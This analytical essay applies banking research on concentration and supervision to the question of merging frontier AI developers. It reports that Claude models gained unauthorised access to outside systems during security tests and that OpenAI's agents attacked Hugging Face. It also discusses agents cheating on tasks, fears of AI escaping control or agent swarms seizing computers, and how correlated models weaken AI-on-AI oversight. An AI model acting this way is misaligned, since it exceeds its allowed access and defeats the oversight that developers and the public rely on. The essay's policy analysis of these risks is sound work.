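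In 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and said the only solution was to share the technology widely so that nobody had the ring. OpenAI is one of the companies that a merger would absorb, so Altman has a stake in whether one happens.

A joint project could have safeguards, such as letting outside companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them, or a law barring it from political lobbying. But Forethought points out that a company with rivals has to offer good products to survive, whereas a single project would do so only as long as policy required it, and might ignore the rules once it was powerful enough.

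Forethought tentatively concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, though it stresses that the question is very uncertain. This view partly assumes that governments could regulate several competing companies well. If they couldn't, the dangers in the race models would be harder to avoid without a merger, but those governments might also struggle to control the merged project.

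## Which banking mechanisms apply to AI developers

Economists who model AI races have not drawn on bank research, so applying banking mechanisms to AI requires inference. Each mechanism depends on conditions that hold for banks but may not hold for AI developers.

### What a developer has to lose

Marcus argued that a valuable franchise restrains a bank. It would also restrain an AI developer if an accident could destroy much of the franchise's value and the expected loss exceeded the reward for hurrying.

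Anthropic's November 2026 filing to go public shows roughly how much money is involved. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, an operating loss of $567 million after a profit the quarter before, and about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing. Sacra, a private research firm, puts revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. The third quarter's net loss of $23.3 billion is less informative about the business because it was mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes.

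Anthropic's franchise consists almost entirely of profits it hopes to earn later, whereas the banks Keeley studied had earned steady profits in protected markets. A bank keeps its charter when it turns down a risky loan, but a developer that turns down a risky step may still lose its customers. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it could get AI to build better AI.

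Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion if it finishes its safety tests. Releasing early would raise that to $1.2 trillion, but with a 10 percent chance of an accident that destroys the company. Early release is then worth $1.08 trillion on average, so the developer goes ahead. It would wait only if the head start added less than about 11 percent to its value, or less than about 2.6 percent if the accident would cost it only a quarter of its value.

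Developers expect the head start to be worth a lot. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic has spoken of a total market of $30 trillion. One percent of that is $300 billion, more than four times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. A company about to sell shares has reason to choose a high figure, but speed would look worthwhile to its managers even if they believed only a small part of it.

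There is little evidence on how much an accident would cost an AI developer. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, and on 9 September it disclosed a fourth. Its revenue grew by about 47 percent that quarter. This suggests that small accidents cost a developer little, but it doesn't show how customers would react to a serious one, since they may have stayed because these incidents did little damage.

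The $895 billion in spending commitments, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace, could weaken restraint further. A developer that paused would lose income but still owe the money, much as a bank still owes its depositors when its loans go bad. Marcus's formula implies that an owner who will otherwise fail gains by gambling. Anthropic was not in that position, since Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in hand, but a developer with less cash and slower growth could be.

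Merging developers into a joint project with no outside rival would help by making a head start worth much less, since the project would lose no customers by waiting. But after an accident its customers would have nowhere else to go, and the government might be unwilling to close the only developer it had. Suarez found that the threat of closure does not restrain a bank whose owners can expect to keep the charter after it fails. Similarly, the prospect of losing its franchise would restrain a joint project only if somebody could credibly take the franchise away.

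This argument may apply less well to AI developers, because they do not simply maximise profit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Amodei, the chief executive, says the company has often given up revenue for its mission. Such commitments could make a developer more careful than the pursuit of profit alone would. But they work only against dangers that its managers recognise, and managers can miss serious ones, as Ireland's bankers did when they lost fortunes on property loans they thought were safe.

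### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. He cited bank supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. A month later, Anthropic gave such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove sensitive information in agreed categories and decides what belongs in them.

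METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), predates this arrangement. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

Anthropic's report had claimed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public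 version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

This is better supervision than Ireland's banks received, because the reviewers judged the substance and published an unwelcome opinion. But METR had no power to make Anthropic change anything. A bank supervisor can demand more capital or close a bank, though the Irish case shows that it may not use those powers.

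The argument that a few large banks are easier to supervise applies to AI to some extent. Experts who can examine a frontier model are scarce, and a single developer would let them all work in one place. It might also have less reason for secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that could speed up other developers. A developer without domestic rivals would lose much of that reason, although it would still have to protect its methods from foreign competitors and thieves.

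On the other side, a single developer would make evaluators more dependent on it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is not independent and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. If one of several developers withdrew access, METR could continue its work at the others and outsiders would notice the difference, but if the only developer withdrew access, METR would have no frontier systems left to examine from inside.

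Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they assess. Governments could remove the financial dependence by paying for evaluations of a joint project, but they would find it harder to replace the developer's cooperation. If governments also owned the project, they would have their own reasons to want favorable results from the evaluators they were paying.

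A merger would also end comparisons between developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in one exercise on the risks of AI agents inside their companies. An evaluator who sees several developers can tell that a precaution is feasible if one of them already takes it. If there were only one developer, the evaluator would have only its word that a better method was impractical. This benefit depends on consistent tests, and Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has warned that reviewers' methods differ too much to compare results easily and that the software around a model can change what it can do.

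Outside scrutiny can help even when the developer makes the discovery. Anthropic's first search for security incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one incident. Staff found the missing transcripts while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. The company had held the evidence since January without understanding it, much as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had information about the bank before they understood what it meant.

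### Which losses would the government cover?

The too-big-to-fail argument applies to a developer's debts if lenders expect the government to repay them. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could guarantee loans for the company's computing centres, which were expected to cost more than $1 trillion. AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) quotes her as saying that this would "really drop the cost of the financing". She soon withdrew the idea, and Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reports her statement that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop.

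Friar described the same subsidy that large banks receive. Suppose a developer must pay 9 percent on its loans without a guarantee and 5 percent with one, and a new computing centre would return 7 percent on average. The developer builds the centre only with the guarantee, and taxpayers then bear much of the loss if demand is lower than expected.

American officials quickly ruled out such support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). But the subsidy depends on whether lenders believe them. In a letter from the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Warren still raised the possibility that OpenAI was deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy to make a rescue unavoidable. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, responded to the general worry about a rescue by arguing that technology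 companies fail all the time and that nothing in the industry is too big to fail.

Albergotti's point is strongest when a rival can take over a failed company's customers and computers, and weaker when the company owes others a lot of money. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress is becoming more likely to spread through it. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank also found that the financial system had been resilient so far.

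Trouble at an AI developer could spread through its spending commitments. Anthropic has promised to spend $895 billion, and some of the suppliers expecting that income may have borrowed against it. If one of five developers failed, its suppliers could rent the computers to the other four. If a joint project had signed all the contracts and then failed, the suppliers would have no comparable customer, and the government would face losses across the whole industry at once. Keeping developers separate would not remove this danger, because disappointing demand for AI could ruin several of them together, a problem Acharya and Yorulmazer called "too many to fail."

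A financial guarantee encourages a developer to borrow and build too much, but it does not directly pay for the damage if an AI system attacks a power grid. Limited liability gives developers an incentive to neglect that kind of accident, even if they expect no rescue. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Even a company with $131 billion in hand could not pay for all of that, and other people would bear the rest whether or not the government had promised to help the company. Easier entry was likewise associated with more bank failures in the nineteenth-century census study, although nobody expected bailouts then.

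A developer's model can also become too important to switch off. Suppose hospitals, banks and the army all run on one model, and evaluators find a dangerous flaw in it. Turning it off would cause immediate harm, while leaving it on might cause no harm for months. With several developers, some users could move to another system. A joint project would be harder to discipline for the same reason that regulators hesitated to let Continental Illinois fail.

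### Common exposure and similar models

Companies that build separate models may still make the same mistakes. This concern grew out of work on algorithmic monoculture, a term borrowed from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models employers who rank job applicants, and shows that they can make worse choices overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces. A shared algorithm repeats its mistakes at every firm, so a good applicant rejected by one is less likely to be hired by another.

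Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models tended to make similar errors even when they shared neither.

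Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. Models that graded other models' answers favoured models similar to themselves. This matters for safety because developers increasingly use one AI system to check another. Two independent checkers that each miss 10 percent of faults would together miss only 1 percent, but if they have the same blind spots, the second catches nothing the first missed and 10 percent still get through.

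These studies are evidence against the assumption that five developers provide five independent designs. The developers train on much of the same text, hire from the same pool of researchers and copy successful methods, so a merger might lose less diversity than it would if their designs were independent. However, the studies used models from 2025 or earlier and mostly asked them questions with known answers, so they do not show that current models would deceive their users or escape control in the same circumstances.

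A shared supplier can also expose several developers to the same failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four incidents it examines to tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup connected them to the real internet. If a supplier made that mistake in tests for several developers, their models could all reach outside systems at once, even if the companies had trained them very differently. The Bank of England sees a similar weakness in finance, where many firms increasingly depend on the same AI technologies and providers.

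Systems that make similar errors could still differ in how often they misbehave. Suppose five developers' AI agents cheat on 1, 4, 10, 30 and 55 percent of their tasks. If a joint project gave every user a system as honest as the best of these, the average rate would fall from 20 percent to 1 percent. That is the main gain a merger could offer here. But the project might instead choose its methods for speed, or as a compromise between its founders.

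The merger would also remove the comparison that makes such figures useful. A rate of 10 percent looks poor next to 1 percent, but if there were only one developer, nobody would know that 1 percent was achievable. Regulators could get much of the benefit without a merger by requiring every developer to meet the best proven standard.

Cheating rates don't measure whether the systems fail together. Two models that each cheat on 10 percent of tasks may do so on the same tasks or on entirely different ones. Z-scores have the same limitation because each one covers a single bank.

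### When one failure is enough

Whether correlation is bad depends on how many failures it takes to cause a disaster. A banking crisis usually requires many banks to fail at about the same time. Some AI harms would require only one developer to fail, for example if a single system escaped control or helped someone make a biological weapon.

Suppose five developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing such a disaster over some period, and their risks are independent. The chance that none of them does is 0.98 multiplied by itself five times, or 90.4 percent. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

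1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6 percent

A single developer that replaced all five would be safer than the five together if its own risk was below 9.6 percent, even if it was more than four times as dangerous as each of them.

Now suppose the five developers' risks are perfectly correlated because they all use the same method, which either works for all or fails for all. The chance of disaster is then 2 percent. Replacing the five with a single developer reduces that chance only if the single developer's own risk is below 2 percent.

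The truth is probably between these extremes. Suppose a flaw common to all five developers causes disaster with probability 1 percent, and each also has its own flaws, which bring its total risk to 2 percent. The chance of at least one failure is then 5.9 percent. The next table compares this with a banking system in which five banks run the same risks, but a crisis requires at least three of them to fail:

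| How the five risks are related | At least one fails | At least three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.6% | 0.008% |
| Half the risk is shared | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Perfectly correlated | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Correlation makes the banking crisis about 260 times as likely, but it makes the AI disaster less likely. Wagner's warning that diversification can make banks fail together therefore does not apply to harms that a single failure can cause. Five similar developers are less likely to cause such harms than five different ones, as long as each is no more dangerous than before. Similar models are more dangerous for harms that build up across many users, such as a flaw that disables hospitals and banks at once. A joint project would supply all of these users with the same model, so harms of this kind would be more likely to be widespread.

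The 9.6 percent threshold also holds only if merging five developers reduces five chances of disaster to one, which might not happen. If accidents happen when a developer trains a new kind of system, a joint project that trained five such systems in turn, each with an independent 2 percent risk, would face the same 9.6 percent risk as five companies that trained one each. A merger reduces the danger only if the joint project takes fewer dangerous steps or takes each one more carefully.

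A merger might also leave some developers out. If four of the five developers merged and the fifth kept an independent 2 percent risk, the total risk would fall only if the merged project kept its own risk below about 7.8 percent. If the fifth developer responded by hurrying and its risk rose to 6 percent, that limit would drop to about 3.8 percent. This case is more realistic than a merger of all five, because most proposals for a Western project leave out Chinese developers.

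Other developers may also be able to contain a disaster that one of them starts. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-designed AI systems to be among the best defences against carelessly built ones. If the other four developers could stop half of the disasters in the example, each developer's effective risk would fall to 1 percent and the total to 4.9 percent. A joint project would have no independent system of equal strength to stop its only system if that went wrong, so it would be safer only if its risk were below 4.9 percent. Similarly, a failing bank can find a buyer more easily when other strong banks remain. Whether one AI system could stop another in time is unknown.

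Nobody can measure any of these probabilities well enough to compare them with a threshold. The arithmetic shows which facts matter, such as how similar the developers' failures would be and how many dangerous steps a joint project would avoid, but it is not evidence that the true figure is near 2 percent.

### Protection when something goes wrong

Banks have several layers of protection that AI developers lack:

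| Protection for banks | What it does | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Absorbs losses and gives owners more to lose | A developer's own money, which can pay for limited damage but cannot undo it |
| Deposit insurance | Removes customers' reason to run | No direct equivalent, because developers do not take deposits |
| Resolution | Closes a failing bank while its essential services continue | A developer can withdraw a model, but users may have no quick replacement |
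| Past failures | Give supervisors and economists many cases to learn from | A small number of incidents, most of them with little damage |

A government can compensate depositors with money, but it could not reverse a catastrophe caused by AI. This difference raises doubts about the comparison with banks, but the mechanisms that explain why owners take risks do not depend on whether the damage is reversible. Irreversible damage strengthens the case for preventing failure rather than relying on cleaning up afterwards. Nyberg drew a similar lesson from Ireland when he recommended limits that a supervisor can enforce without predicting a crash. In November 2026 Amodei proposed laws that would include "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, along with required testing and audits. Such a limit would resemble Canada's cap on bank borrowing if evaluators could measure compliance. But measuring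 the speed of AI research is harder than dividing a bank's assets by its capital, and METR reported considerable uncertainty about how to interpret the evidence it saw at Anthropic.

Another doubt is that banks fail through runs, and nobody can run on an AI developer in the same way. Diamond and Dybvig's model and the research on uninsured deposits therefore do not apply directly. The franchise value argument still applies, since Carlson and colleagues found that banks lent more cautiously where entry was harder, and owners can be cautious without the threat of a run. Common exposure also remains relevant, because it can ruin banks that owe each other nothing. Research on owners' incentives should therefore carry more weight for AI than research on panics, which should carry little.

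The shortage of past AI failures is a harder objection to answer. Economists have dozens of banking crises to study and still disagree about whether concentration makes them less likely, and there is no comparable record of AI disasters. The best reply is that small incidents provide some evidence before a large one occurs, as rising loan losses do at a bank. Amodei treats the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a warning for every developer, and says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry.

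Small incidents can also reassure people too much. In the network of four banks described earlier, losses up to a certain size did limited harm, but a slightly larger one brought down all four. METR judged the risk at Anthropic to be low mainly because it considered the models not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. A record of harmless incidents with weaker models may therefore be weak evidence about the safety of later models.

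Several developers produce more varied incidents to learn from than one does, provided that they disclose them. A joint project could share lessons more easily among its staff, who would not have to keep trade secrets from each other as rival developers do. But it would have more control over what outsiders heard. Bank supervisors learned much of what they know from failures that could not be hidden, and investigators in Ireland and Iceland could read the banks' files only after the banks had collapsed.
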